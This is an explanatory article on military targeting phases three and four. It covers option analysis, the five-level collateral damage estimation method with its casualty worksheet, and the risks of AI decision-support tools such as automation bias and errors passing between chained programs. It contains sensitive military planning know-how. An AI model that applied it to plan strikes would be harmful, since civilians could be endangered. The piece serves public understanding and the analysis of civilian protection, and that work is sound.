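# How AI-supported military targeting analyses weapon and delivery options before a commander chooses

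## What happens between naming a target and choosing how to strike it?

Military targeting means selecting what to act against and matching a suitable response to each target. After a target is named, a headquarters staff estimates what a strike would gain and whom it would harm, identifies which weapons and means of delivery could work, and rules out any option that would break the law or the commander's orders. The commander then chooses one of the remaining options, or none. Armed forces now use software at each of these steps, some of it built on artificial intelligence (AI).

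Suppose an enemy army repairs its supply trucks in a depot on the edge of a town. Apartment blocks stand across the road, and a civilian bus company rents one of the depot's sheds. The attacker's staff has good pictures of the depot and has put it on its target list. Before anyone can order a strike, someone has to ask what the strike is for. *Beyond Targeting*, a study of military planning from a Georgetown University research centre (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), observes that the right weapon against a building depends on whether the attacker wants to disable it temporarily, disable it permanently, or destroy its contents and leave it intact. Stopping repairs for a weekend is a different task from stopping them for the rest of the war, and the two may endanger the apartments to different degrees.

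Once a target has been named, the staff has to find out whether the trucks are still at the depot, how many people sleep across the road, and how many are home at noon. It also has to establish which aircraft or guns can reach the depot, whether standing orders forbid any of them, and who has the authority to approve the strike. The staff must also ask whether it needs a weapon at all. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* gives the example of an enemy who buys satellite pictures. Before any fighting starts, diplomats might persuade the seller to stop, or the government might buy up the bandwidth itself.

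An *option* is a weapon or other means, together with a way of delivering it, matched to one target. A staff may have several options for the depot, or none that it can use. According to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), knowing that something is a potential target is not enough for a commander to determine which means, if any, the law permits against it.

### The six phases

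The United States organises this work in a six-phase *joint targeting cycle*, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe in *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). "Joint" means that the cycle spans the army, navy and air force. NATO follows the cycle closely.

1. **Objectives and guidance.** The commander states what the campaign has to achieve, which kinds of target come first and what the force may do to them.
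2. **Target development.** Analysts study the enemy as a set of connected systems, look for the parts whose loss would matter, and check each candidate against the commander's aims and the law.
3. **Capabilities analysis.** The staff matches possible means to each target, tests whether each option is feasible and assesses its likely effects.
4. **Commander's decision and force assignment.** The staff assigns available forces to targets, and the commander approves, changes or rejects the plan.
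5. **Mission planning and execution.** The units that received the orders plan their part in detail and carry it out.
6. **Assessment.** The staff compares what happened with what the commander wanted and recommends whether to act again.

This section covers phases three and four of the targeting cycle. When phase three begins, the depot already has an intelligence file and a place on a target list. By the end of phase four, a commander has approved or rejected a plan for it. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, steps from different phases can run at the same time, and the results of one round shape the next. For instance, analysts should raise concern for the apartments in phase two, when they first note the undesired effects a strike might have, and in phase three the staff looks for ways to reduce those effects.

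The depot matters only because of what its trucks do for the enemy. The U.S. Air Force warns its staffs against "target servicing", which means matching available resources to a list of targets without considering the commander's objectives. That warning predates the current enthusiasm for AI, but it is quite relevant to any program designed to match weapons to a list quickly.

### Planned targets and targets that turn up

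The time the staff has to do this work varies enormously. In *deliberate targeting*, it knows about the target early enough to plan. For air operations, the staff normally plans about 72 to 96 hours ahead and produces an air tasking order, which assigns missions for a 24-hour period. Because each order takes days to prepare, the U.S. Air Force usually has five going at once: one being assessed, one being carried out and three at different stages of preparation. Some deliberate targets have a set time, while others are "on call", meaning that planners have prepared the action and are waiting for the moment to carry it out.

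*Dynamic targeting* deals with targets that appear, or become important, too late for deliberate targeting, usually within the current day's operations. The difference is timing, and the U.S. Air Force says it is a mistake to think that deliberate targeting is for buildings and dynamic targeting is for things that move. A strike on the depot is deliberate if it is on Thursday's order, but a strike on the depot's yard is dynamic if rocket launchers pull in on Tuesday night and the commander wants them hit within the hour.

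The boundary between deliberate and dynamic targeting is not sharp. Under NATO procedures, staffs plan on-call targets by the deliberate method but normally engage them by the dynamic one. The U.S. Field Artillery Association's *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting* finds no clear distinction in the US manual on joint air operations. It asks what to call a target that planners had selected for action if a sensor then finds it and an unassigned aircraft or gun strikes it. NATO's procedures for both methods exclude soldiers' actions in close combat or self-defence.

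For software, the difference that matters most between deliberate and dynamic targeting is time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco trace the 72-hour air planning timeline to the Vietnam War, and one of them watched it frustrate General Tommy Franks during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Franks had trouble with targets his staff already knew about. If a commander decides that a few dozen known targets must be hit tomorrow instead of next week, there are too many for the few aircraft kept on alert for dynamic targeting, and it is too late to swap them into the deliberate plan. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI could shorten the cycle enough to solve this problem. They may be right, but the 72 hours also give people time to notice changes at a target, such as a bus company moving in, and a faster cycle would still need that check.

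### Who does the work

An *intelligence analyst* establishes what the depot does for the enemy and how certain that is. A *targeteer*, whom the U.S. Air Force describes as a specialist trained in analysing targets and developing solutions, turns that intelligence into something planners can use and works with both the intelligence and the operations staff. The *weaponeer* then does the *weaponeering*, which is working out what type and quantity of means would produce the effect the commander wants. The weaponeer may conclude that no available means would produce it.

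The *collateral damage analyst* uses a standard procedure called *collateral damage estimation* (CDE) to estimate the risk to the people in the apartments and to their homes. NATO allows only analysts certified in the method to make this estimate. A *legal adviser* checks the target and the proposed action against the law and the *rules of engagement*, the orders that set out when, where and how a force may use violence. Those orders may be stricter than the law but not looser. The *commander* makes the decision and, under NATO's doctrine, remains responsible for targeting.

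The people involved vary slightly between forces. For example, NATO wants a gender adviser to review targets before the staff validates them, but the United States has stated on record that it does not accept this requirement.

These people may work on different continents. After the air campaign over Libya in 2011, Major General Margaret Woodward, who then commanded US Air Forces Africa, credited the Air Force Targeting Center, a support organisation, with about 75 per cent of the campaign's targets, 90 per cent of its weaponeering solutions and roughly three-quarters of its collateral damage work. Well before AI arrived, commanders were therefore relying on estimates made by other people at a distance, but they could ask those people how they had reached them.

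NATO calls for formal records of decisions and of the advice behind them, especially in phases two and four. It puts less emphasis on records in phase three, when the staff narrows the options, so an option dropped early may be less well documented than the one the commander approved.

### Three rules of law

Three rules from the law of armed conflict apply throughout this process. *Distinction* requires an attacker to distinguish military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at military objectives. *Precautions in attack* require an attacker to do what is feasible to verify the target and to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, including through the choice of weapon and method. "Feasible" means practically possible, given the circumstances and the information reasonably available at the time. *Proportionality* forbids an attack whose expected civilian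 harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.

Distinction mainly concerns the depot. Army trucks under repair make it a plausible military objective, but the bus company makes it what soldiers call a *dual-use* facility. Allies disagree on how to describe these. Under NATO's text, a dual-use facility may or may not be a valid military objective. Germany objected that it is one by definition, and the United States that an object either is a military objective or is not. On any of these readings, harm to the families across the road must still be considered.

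Precautions and proportionality depend on the option as much as on the depot. Striking the depot with a large bomb at midnight, when the apartments are full, might be plainly excessive, while using a smaller weapon on the same depot at another hour might not be. A legal adviser who approved the depot as a target in phase two therefore still has to assess each option. The rule of precautions also gives the staff reason to compare options. If one would stop the repairs with less danger to the apartments, they cannot choose another merely because it was listed first.

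Proportionality requires someone to weigh expected deaths and ruined homes against an expected military gain. The two have no common unit, and the rule does not supply a numerical limit. In practice, commanders and their superiors often add *commander's limits*, which are restrictions and thresholds they set before the staff compares options. These limits are easier to put into software than the test of whether harm is "excessive", but they do not replace it. Under NATO doctrine, a commander whose plan falls within the approved level of collateral damage must still decide whether the harm would be excessive.

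### What the software is

An *AI decision-support system* is software that uses AI to gather data, produce estimates or suggest actions to a human decision-maker. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support systems to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees that people wrote by hand. Developers now train many of them on data instead.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco find no agreed definition of such a system in the literature and list six functions instead. The system takes in many kinds of data and stores them together. It generates information suited to each user, so an artillery officer and a supply planner see different things. It also lets users build their own displays and reports, automates some of the steps that follow a decision, shares information with other authorised users, and connects directly to other military systems so that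 users don't have to retype coordinates.

An *autonomous weapon* selects and engages targets without human input at the time of the attack, unlike a decision-support system, which gives its output to a person who may ignore it. Autonomous weapons have existed for decades, among them missiles that home in on radar, and many contained no AI in the modern sense.

Requiring human approval does distinguish decision-support systems from autonomous ones, but how much this matters depends on how carefully the person reviews the options. Maven Smart System, a US decision-support system, can pass target information and fire orders to artillery units automatically once a human approves. The approval is a decision if the human has studied the options, but if they have only ten seconds to press a button, the arrangement is closer to autonomy than the term "decision support" suggests. Wood and colleagues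 worry in particular about *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and about how merely seeing a recommendation can influence a person's judgement.

"AI" is also an unhelpfully broad word. At least three kinds of program matter here, and they go wrong in different ways.

An *image classifier* learns from labelled pictures to recognise what is in new ones. It can fail by misidentifying objects. For example, a classifier trained on photographs of army trucks in a desert may label snow-covered buses as military vehicles.

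An *optimisation algorithm* searches a large number of combinations for the one that scores best under rules somebody has written. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think this kind of program well suited to sharing out aircraft among hundreds of targets, and compare the task to the scheduling that parcel companies do. Its typical failure is to solve the wrong problem correctly. If the map data omit the apartments, or the rules put no cost on harming the people in them, the program will return an excellent plan for a depot in an empty field. (An optimiser that learns nothing from data would not even count as AI under the definition that Wood and colleagues adopt. It can do just as much damage.)

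A *language model* is trained on a large amount of text to generate new text, and a staff might use one to summarise intelligence reports or draft the briefing on the options. It can write fluent sentences that its sources do not support. It can also leave out a qualification, which is harder to spot because the resulting summary contains nothing false.

Wood and colleagues argue from such differences that a criticism of one system often doesn't apply to another. They compare a face-recognition system, which might produce false matches or be biased by people's appearance, with a program that analyses intercepted speech, which might mistake a harmless local expression for a threat. Evidence that one system is reliable often doesn't apply to another either. For example, a classifier's good record with trucks is no reason to trust the optimiser that uses its results.

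Many products combine several of these programs, so an error in one can carry through to the next. Suppose the classifier counts twelve army trucks at the depot, but nine of them are buses. The optimiser cannot check the figure, so it ranks the depot's options as though a strike would destroy twelve army trucks. The language model then writes this up for the commander in a clear paragraph that gives the number without showing where it came from.

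## What are the stages, and what does each pass to the next?

The 2018 edition of *Joint Publication 3-60*, which the Pentagon released under freedom of information, is still the fullest public account of how a staff gets from a named target to an order. A newer edition dates from 2024, but outsiders can't easily find out what changed because web access to current joint publications requires a military access card, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's chart of the series, *Joint Doctrine Pubs* (2025).

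The main structure seems to remain in use. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) still has lessons on capabilities analysis and on the commander's decision and force assignment. Students also spend two hours listing *asset-target interactions*, the US term for options, and briefing their recommendations. The syllabus doesn't divide the phases into steps, so the nine steps described here date from 2018, and some may have changed.

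In the table, a *component* is a major part of a joint force with its own commander, such as the air component. Where the Joint Chiefs of Staff don't name a recipient for a product, the table gives the people who need it next.

| Step | Input | Product | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Phase three** | | | |
| Target vulnerability analysis | The target's critical elements, from phase two | The weak points whose loss would reduce what the target does for the enemy | Component planners and weaponeers |
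| Capabilities assignment | Those weak points, and data on available means | A list of options | Staff who check feasibility |
| Feasibility assessment | The list of options, and the authorities and restrictions that apply | A shorter list of feasible options | Analysts who estimate effects |
| Effects estimate | Each feasible option | Its expected effects, including collateral damage | Targeteers who prepare the phase-four files |
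| **Phase four** | | | |
| Consolidate results | The work of phases two and three | A summary file on each target | Component planners |
| Assemble data on friendly forces | Reports on units, munitions, weather and restrictions | A picture of what is available and what constrains it | Component planners |
| Assign forces | The summary files and the picture of available forces | A draft plan that gives each target its forces, timing and support | The component commander |
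| Present recommendations | The draft plan and the reasons for it | Approval, rejection or changes | Staff who write the orders |
| Issue orders | The approved plan | Tasking orders | Combat, support and intelligence units |

### From a target to a list of options

Vulnerability analysis starts from the target's *critical elements*, the parts that matter most to its function. In the depot these might be the repair bays, the stock of spare parts or the electricity supply. How vulnerable they are depends partly on the target's *cushion*, the disruption it can absorb and still function. If half the repair bays usually stand idle, for example, closing a quarter may not delay any trucks. It also depends on the target's *reserves*, the stored supplies it can use when normal supply stops.

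Capabilities assignment pairs these weak points with ways of acting on them. The component commander assigns the capabilities, and the weaponeer works out how much of each is needed for the desired effect. The Joint Chiefs tell planners not to arbitrarily exclude any capability that could create the effect, including those of civilian agencies. The list can grow quickly, since three weak points and four possible means give up to twelve pairings, and varying the timing or delivery method adds more.

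The feasibility assessment then shortens the list. In an example from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a weapon could neutralise a target, but the option is unfeasible because the force has no authority to use lethal means in that country and would not be granted it.

In the effects estimate, analysts trace what each remaining option would do, beginning with its direct result. Collateral damage counts as a "second-order" effect, a term that refers to how the harm arises, not how much it matters. Analysts then trace further consequences, such as a diplomatic dispute or the cost of rebuilding after the war. They also have to consider effects outside the depot, because an option that cuts its electricity might cause no blast damage across the road but still leave the apartments without heating.

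The Joint Chiefs warn that each of these estimates applies to one pairing under particular conditions, and that quite small changes in those conditions can alter the result. An estimate of how well a weapon works also leaves out whether the aircraft or missile carrying it will survive to reach the target.

### From options to an order

At the start of phase four, targeteers condense their work into a file for each target. It contains what they know about the target, the number of assets each solution requires, the collateral damage estimates and the *attrition calculations*, which estimate how likely the weapon is to reach the target.

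The attrition calculations can change which option looks best. In an invented example, option A has a 0.8 chance of stopping repairs if it arrives and a 0.75 chance of arriving, so its overall chance is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Option B has only a 0.7 chance of stopping repairs if it arrives, but a 0.95 chance of arriving, so its overall chance is about 0.67. This calculation treats arrival as all or nothing. Weaponeers' figures may already include the chance of arrival, so anyone comparing options needs to know whether they do.

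The file normally lists several solutions for a target or for each aimpoint, in order of effectiveness. The first option is therefore the most likely to work, but it may not endanger the fewest people. The Joint Chiefs require a collateral damage estimate for each anticipated weapon type and want commanders to see it beside the weaponeering results. But one estimate per weapon type may be too coarse for the depot, where the same weapon could arrive at noon or at midnight.

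Planners next work out what their own side can use by checking which aircraft are under repair, where the munitions are, what weather is forecast and what the rules of engagement allow. Then they assign forces, add supporting aircraft and set the timing. They may have to drop the targeteers' preferred option, for example if the aircraft best suited to the depot is needed for a more urgent mission. They also sometimes schedule targets out of priority order to make the whole plan work.

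Planners then recommend a plan to the component commander and explain why they chose it. Once the component commander approves it, the joint force commander normally hears a summary. The joint force commander's formal decision is whether to approve, reject or change a draft list of prioritised targets.

By the time the commander sees a plan, planners have usually done most of the choosing and narrowed the depot's several options to one, though the commander can ask about the others. Software that ranks or discards options would also be used mainly at this earlier stage, before the commander sees anything.

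After approval, the staff issues tasking orders to the units. The Joint Chiefs want the reasoning sent with the orders, because planners pair weapons and targets using standard performance figures, and the units may have newer or more specific ones.

### A simpler order for software

A designer of AI support for this work might reduce it to three stages. The software would estimate the military advantage of a strike and its harm to civilians, assess the available munitions and ways of delivering them, and remove any options that break the commander's limits. It would then present the remaining options. This is easier to follow than nine steps, and it sensibly aims to avoid working out how to reach a target that isn't worth striking.

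The expected harm depends on the target, the weapon, the means of delivery and the hour of the attack. At the beginning the software has only the target, so it has to assume the other three or report something less specific, such as the number of people who live nearby.

Suppose there are three options for attacking the depot. A large weapon would kill an expected 12 civilians at midnight or 4 at noon, and a smaller weapon at noon would kill an expected 1. The commander will not consider any option with an expected toll above 5. If the software assumes the worst case at the start, it drops the depot, even though both noon options are within the limit. If it assumes the best case, it passes the depot on with an expected toll of 1. If the smaller weapon then turns out to be unavailable and a noon attack impossible, the staff is left with the midnight option, still listed with an expected toll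 of 1 instead of 12.

An early estimate is useful as a rough guide to how much care a target needs, but the software must replace it with a new estimate for each option once the weapon, delivery and time are settled. The limits should be applied to these new estimates, because the early one may describe a strike that nobody carries out.

The advantage also depends on the option. Closing the depot for a weekend brings less advantage than closing it for good, so a fair comparison has to weigh each option's advantage against the harm from that same option. If the depot had a single advantage score, it would be easy to mistakenly compare the advantage of destroying it with the harm from a weapon that would only damage the roof.

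The doctrinal order avoids this problem because analysts estimate effects only after they have a definite option. Its weakness is that staffs test feasibility first, so an option that fails the test never gets a harm estimate. This saves the certified analysts work, and the missing estimate usually doesn't matter, because staffs don't need to know how many people a strike would have killed if it was unlawful anyway.

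Some obstacles are less permanent than a legal prohibition, though. Suppose the only aircraft that carries the smaller weapon would have to cross a neighbouring country that hasn't given permission. The staff removes that option as unfeasible and continues with the larger weapon. If the commander had known that the smaller weapon would reduce expected deaths from 4 to 1, asking the neighbour's government for permission might have seemed worth the delay. A sensible remedy would be for the staff to record why each option failed and make at least a rough harm estimate for those that could still be made feasible.

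A staff can check whether it has permission to use a weapon before it estimates harm, but it can apply a limit on expected deaths only after estimating them. The US procedure therefore includes a second check after the effects estimate, and some strikes with high expected collateral damage go to the Secretary of Defense or the President for a decision. A three-stage program that filters only at the end could apply both kinds of limit there, but it would estimate harm for many options that the law or the rules of engagement already excluded.

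### Going back a step

In practice, staffs often return to earlier phases. For instance, analysts propose aimpoints in phase two, but the right aimpoint depends partly on the means, which the staff doesn't match to the target until phase three. While comparing options, the staff may also find that nobody knows whether the bus company still rents its shed. That question goes back to the intelligence staff, who may need new images before anyone can finish the estimate.

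Sometimes no available force can create the effect the commander asked for. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the component commander can then change the desired effect, look for other means or accept that this targeting cycle will not achieve it. The component commander may also need to ask the joint force commander to change the objective. If a program must always return its best option, the staff would see a poor option at the top of the list instead of a message that nothing suitable exists.

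Intelligence agencies may also want a target left alone. If the depot's radio traffic reveals where the enemy's trucks are going, a strike would end a useful source. The agencies raise such concerns in phase two, and the Joint Chiefs want them to have another chance in phase four, especially if a lot of time has passed.

After the commander approves an option, the unit that receives the order may still change its tactics to protect its crew, and this can change what happens at the target. If the unit strikes at a different hour or delivers the weapon in a different way, it is in effect carrying out a different option, so someone has to redo the harm estimate the commander saw.

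### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

For air operations, these steps have to fit into a timetable. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe the notional US schedule, which counts down to the start of the day the aircraft fly.

| Stage | Hours before execution | Duration | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | 12 hours | Air operations directive |
| Target development and nomination | 60 to 36 | 24 hours | Prioritised target list |
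| Weaponeering and allocation | 48 to 18 | 30 hours | Master air attack plan |
| Production and dissemination of orders | 18 to 12 | 6 hours | Air tasking order and related instructions |
| Execution | From 0 | 24 hours | Missions flown |
| Assessment | During execution and afterwards | Continuous | Reports for later cycles |

Weaponeering and allocation take 30 hours, more than any other stage of preparation. They correspond roughly to phase three and the middle of phase four. *Allocation* divides the available aircraft, crews and weapons among all the planned missions. The resulting master air attack plan lists which of them go to which target and when.

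Thirty hours is a short time because the cycle routinely deals with hundreds of targets. A single team working through 300 of them in turn would have six minutes for each. Staffs divide the work among many people, but the figure helps explain why they want software. The schedule has no separate period for collateral damage estimation. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention guidance on it only among the things planners need for weaponeering.

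The stages also overlap. Weaponeering begins 48 hours before execution, but the target list stays open until 36 hours before, so for 12 hours weaponeers are working on targets that may still be removed. Adding a target after the list closes is harder, because it can mean taking an aircraft from another mission. That affects the aircraft's refuelling, its escort and the target it was supposed to strike, and planners seldom have time to work through all these changes by hand.

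Planners rarely know exactly which aircraft will be ready two days later. Flying units instead promise a set number of missions a day, with a general-purpose weapon load agreed in advance. Planners at the air operations centre match targets to these missions and leave the detailed planning to the units. If a target needs a special load, people at the centre and the unit have to work it out together. This system is reasonable, but it makes the standard load the easiest choice. If the option that best protects the apartments needs a different load, somebody has to spend scarce time arranging it.

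Errors can also arise between stages. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that staffs have recently done most of the work on the target list in spreadsheets and slides. Classification rules and poor connections often force them to edit separate copies, which then diverge. Suppose the army moves out of the depot and aid workers turn it into a clinic. One headquarters moves it from the target list to the *no-strike list*, which names places protected by law or the rules of engagement. A planner using yesterday's spreadsheet could still assign an aircraft to strike it. A shared database would help and would need little AI.

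The study predicts that AI will shorten some steps of the cycle more than others. It says AI is unlikely to do weaponeering reliably, but estimates that allocation might take a few hours instead of the present 12 to 18. Producing the orders could take little longer than reviewing them. The study also warns that senior officers who see some steps speed up may underestimate the time people still need for difficult judgements.

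### When the target won't wait

Dynamic targeting has its own sequence: find the target, fix its position, track it, "target" it, engage it and assess the result. The "target" step contains most of phases three and four. During this step, the staff confirms that the target is valid, deals with restrictions, does the weaponeering, draws up options, estimates collateral damage and makes sure that friendly forces are out of the way. Someone with the authority also approves an option.

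The restrictions are an input to this step, so the staff knows from the start what it may not do. To save time, the staff can start working on options while sensors are still following the target. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may be able to perform the whole sequence by itself, with what the Joint Chiefs of Staff call a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

The general standard of care is supposed to remain the same, although the staff may describe the target in less detail. Much of the time is saved because the joint force commander has already set priorities and said how much risk is acceptable, so officers on the spot don't need to ask. The acceptable risk can be higher for an urgent target. In a major war, for example, a commander may accept more danger to civilians to strike weapons of mass destruction quickly, while a limited operation may call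 for slower coordination.

Preparation is less helpful when the situation has changed. When the rocket launchers pull into the depot's yard on Tuesday night, the staff already has a file on the place, with a count of the people across the road and a harm estimate for Thursday's planned strike. That estimate is for a noon strike on the repair bays, but the launchers are in the yard at a time when nearly everyone is at home. The staff can still use the count of residents if it covers the night, but they need a new harm estimate for the new option.

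### Working with allies

US commanders in a multinational force follow the alliance's procedures where the United States has ratified them. They follow unratified procedures as far as US law and doctrine allow. NATO's common targeting doctrine dates from 2021, and European members use it alongside their own national rules and reservations.

An option's feasibility can depend on who would carry it out. One government may forbid its pilots to fly a strike that an ally's pilots may fly with the same weapon, so the staff has to check feasibility separately for each nation. If software stored a single set of permissions for the whole coalition, its list of options would include missions that some pilots had to refuse, or leave out ones that an ally could have flown.

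## How is harm to civilians estimated before a strike?

US analysts estimate civilian harm by following a written procedure that applies across the armed forces. The procedure is set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology*, whose 2009 and 2015 editions are public. Later editions, including one from 2021, are restricted to military and government users. The current edition seems to date from July 2024, since the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) cites an edition of that date. Students on that course still learn the five levels of analysis described in the 2015 edition, so that edition is probably a good guide to the method, though some details will have changed.

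The estimate covers only the expected harm in the proportionality comparison, and the commander does the weighing. France's joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), describes its method as a decision-support tool "rather than a restrictive framework". The Joint Chiefs of Staff similarly tell commanders that other factors, such as the mission and the danger to their own forces, may outweigh the estimate, and that the method should not be the sole reason to delay fire on a lawful target. The legal ban on excessive harm still applies.

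### Five questions

In its simplest form, the method consists of five questions that someone has to answer before any attack:

1. Has someone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians, protected buildings or hazards such as chemical stores within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon, or a different way of using it, reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
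4. If not, how many civilian casualties would the attack probably cause?
5. Would that harm be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

In 2009 the Joint Chiefs phrased the casualty question as how many people would be injured or killed, so "casualties" here includes injuries as well as deaths.

*Positive identification* means reasonable certainty that the object is a legitimate military target. The Joint Chiefs say in both editions that, according to feedback from operations, most collateral damage incidents come from misidentified targets, but they give no figures. If the depot on the edge of town is actually a bus garage, an analyst can estimate the danger to the apartments correctly and still miss most of the harm.

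The collateral damage analyst checks that someone else has identified the target and stops work if nobody has. The Joint Chiefs reworded the question about identification in 2015 to make clear that identifying the target isn't the analyst's job.

### Five levels of analysis

To check whether a strike would endanger civilians, the analyst draws a *collateral hazard area* around the target. The area's size depends on the weapon, the weapon's accuracy and how the force uses it. If the area contains no civilian buildings or other objects of concern, the analyst records a "low" estimate and can normally stop. Otherwise the estimate is "high", and the analyst moves to the next level, where the area is usually smaller because the analyst assumes a narrower choice of weapons or a more careful way of using them.

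| Level | What the analyst assumes | What can reduce the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | Almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory | Nothing yet. The analyst looks for civilians, dual-use buildings and hazards |
| 2. General analysis | Any guided weapon | Ruling out unguided weapons |
| 3. Weaponeering analysis | A particular warhead | Choosing another warhead or fuze setting |
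| 4. Refined analysis | A particular warhead and fuze setting, and the construction of the buildings nearby | Stricter fuze settings and, where useful, a recommended direction of approach |
| 5. Casualty analysis | The option that remains, and the number of people nearby | Restricting the hour of the attack |

Between Levels 4 and 5, the analyst can also consider moving the aimpoint or account for walls and buildings that would shield civilians. The analyst skips Level 2 for unguided weapons, and the Joint Chiefs strongly discourage commanders from using these weapons at Level 4 if guided ones are available.

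A low estimate at Level 1 leaves the commander free to use nearly any weapon, while one at Level 4 applies only to the warhead and fuze setting that the analyst assumed. The analyst would send the depot to Level 5 even if an earlier estimate were low, because the bus company's shed makes it dual-use, and every dual-use target needs a casualty estimate.

These precautions can make a strike less effective or put the aircrew at greater risk. For example, a fuze that makes the weapon burst underground may reduce the danger to people in the street but also leave the repair bays undamaged. A direction of approach that protects the apartments may take the aircraft over air defences. The Joint Chiefs therefore describe the method as a balance between the risks of failing in the mission, losing their own people and harming civilians. If the crew finds the recommended approach impractical, commanders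 can go ahead without it, choose another weapon, create the effect by other means or abort the mission.

Precautions can also work against each other. A burst above the ground does less damage to buildings but puts people outdoors in more danger. Moving the aimpoint away from the apartments reduces the danger to them, but the Joint Chiefs point out that it sometimes allows a force to use a larger warhead.

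### What "low" means

A low estimate still leaves some danger. At the first three levels, the danger counts as acceptable if an unprotected person standing in the open has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. At Level 4, it counts as acceptable if blast would cause less than 1 per cent structural damage to nearby buildings, on the reasoning that people indoors are mostly hurt by collapsing structures and debris.

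The Joint Chiefs acknowledge in both editions that the Level 4 test has a gap, because nobody had characterised the effects of debris thrown by blast. Forces had nonetheless observed in operations that this debris was a significant hazard to civilians. A building can therefore pass the structural test while people behind its windows are still in some danger.

At Level 5, "low" instead means that the casualty estimate is no higher than the casualty cut-off value for the operation. If that value were 10, an option with 9 expected casualties would be "low". A commander who sees only the label, or a program that filters options by it, could treat this option the same as one with no civilians nearby, so the estimate has to be included with the label.

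### Counting the people

For a casualty estimate, the analyst fills in a worksheet. Each building in the hazard area gets its own line, with this calculation:

**Estimated casualties = (affected floor area ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor**

The affected floor area is the building's total floor area (length times width times number of floors) multiplied by the fraction inside the hazard area. The *casualty factor* is one of two fixed values that account for the protection a building gives and its distance from the point of impact.

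Suppose the apartment block has 40,000 square feet of floor space. The large weapon would affect 20 per cent of it, and the smaller weapon 5 per cent. With an invented casualty factor of 0.5, the worksheet gives the figures used earlier for the depot:

| Option | Affected area (sq ft) | People per 1,000 sq ft | Casualty factor | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large weapon, midnight | 8,000 | 3 | 0.5 | 12 |
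| Large weapon, noon | 8,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Smaller weapon, noon | 2,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Analysts take the number of people per 1,000 square feet from a table for the region. The table has rows for apartments, schools, hospitals, warehouses and other types of building, and columns for day, night and special events such as religious holidays. A building's type also matters for the blast estimate, because its construction affects how well it withstands blast.

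If someone has watched the apartments and counted the residents, the analyst should use that count instead of the table. The Joint Chiefs add that the count is valid only while the observation continues. This condition is demanding and would be easy to forget once the count is in a file.

The worksheet so far leaves out people in the depot itself. Suppose 20 people work in the affected part at noon and none at midnight. Because the depot is dual-use, the analyst must count all 20 as civilian casualties unless there is intelligence that they are not civilians. The large weapon's noon estimate rises from 4 to 24, so midnight now has the lower estimate, at 12. If an intelligence officer then establishes that 19 of the 20 are soldiers, the noon estimate falls to 5 and is again the lower one, although the weapon and the apartments are unchanged.

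Errors in the worksheet multiply one another. If the apartments hold twice as many people as the table suggests because relatives from a bombed village have moved in, the midnight estimate should be 24 instead of 12. If the analyst has also halved the affected area by mistake, it should be 48. Analysts round the total up to a whole number, and the worksheet has no column for a range, so a reader can't tell from the "12" how reliable the estimate is.

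The Joint Chiefs require analysts to tell the commander about the assumptions, errors and uncertainties behind the precautions they have used, and forbid them to present the estimate of civilian harm as a precise "casualty count".

### Who may make an estimate

Analysts must be both *qualified* and *certified*. They become qualified by passing an approved course, and certified when their own workplace has checked that they can make accurate estimates under supervision. Certification should also cover local rules of engagement if the work supports a regional command. The two terms had the opposite meanings before the 2015 edition. An analyst who makes no estimates for a year must be certified again.

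The course at the Joint Targeting School takes five days. Students spend about 18 hours in lectures and 12 on practical exercises, then take a practical and a written exam. They need 80 per cent in each, and anyone who fails either exam has to retake the whole course. NATO, Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands run schools that use the same course materials, so allied analysts should at least be making the same calculation.

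In dynamic targeting there may be no time for a certified analyst to make the estimate. Aircrew, or soldiers who direct fire from the ground, can then make a *field estimate*, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a "degraded mode" of the method and acknowledge it can increase risk. They want somebody in the approval chain to be a certified analyst, and they normally don't allow field estimates to use Level 4.

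A pilot looking at a screen may therefore make the estimate for a strike on the rocket launchers in the depot's yard on Tuesday night, when the apartments are full. The most hurried version of the method can easily be the one used when civilians are in the most danger.

### What the method leaves out

Critics of collateral damage estimation say it leaves out secondary explosions, people passing through the area, and later effects such as the loss of water or power. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge the first two omissions.

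A *secondary explosion* happens when a strike sets off something else, such as ammunition or fuel. The 2015 edition excludes them on the ground that nobody can consistently measure or predict them. (The 2009 edition's list of exclusions doesn't mention them.) Commanders should "remain cognizant" of the extra risk, but the worksheet has no line for it. A depot full of army trucks probably contains fuel, and may contain ammunition that nobody knows about. The danger to the apartments could therefore be much greater than the estimate, even if the analyst followed every rule.

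The method also leaves out people whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty, such as pedestrians and people in passing cars. The road between the depot and the apartments counts as empty unless someone has watched it long enough to find a pattern. This is understandable, since an analyst working two days ahead can't know who will be on a town road at noon, but an average would be closer than zero.

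The treatment of later effects is less consistent. Analysts consider toxic chemical releases, floods and fires, and specialist agencies can add casualty estimates for some of these hazards to the total. Power lines that serve civilians count as protected objects. However, if an option would unavoidably damage such a line and nothing else nearby is at risk, the 2015 edition still gives the option a "low" estimate at Level 5. The worksheet's casualty estimate is zero because the line has no occupants, and the calculation leaves out patients who depend on the electricity.

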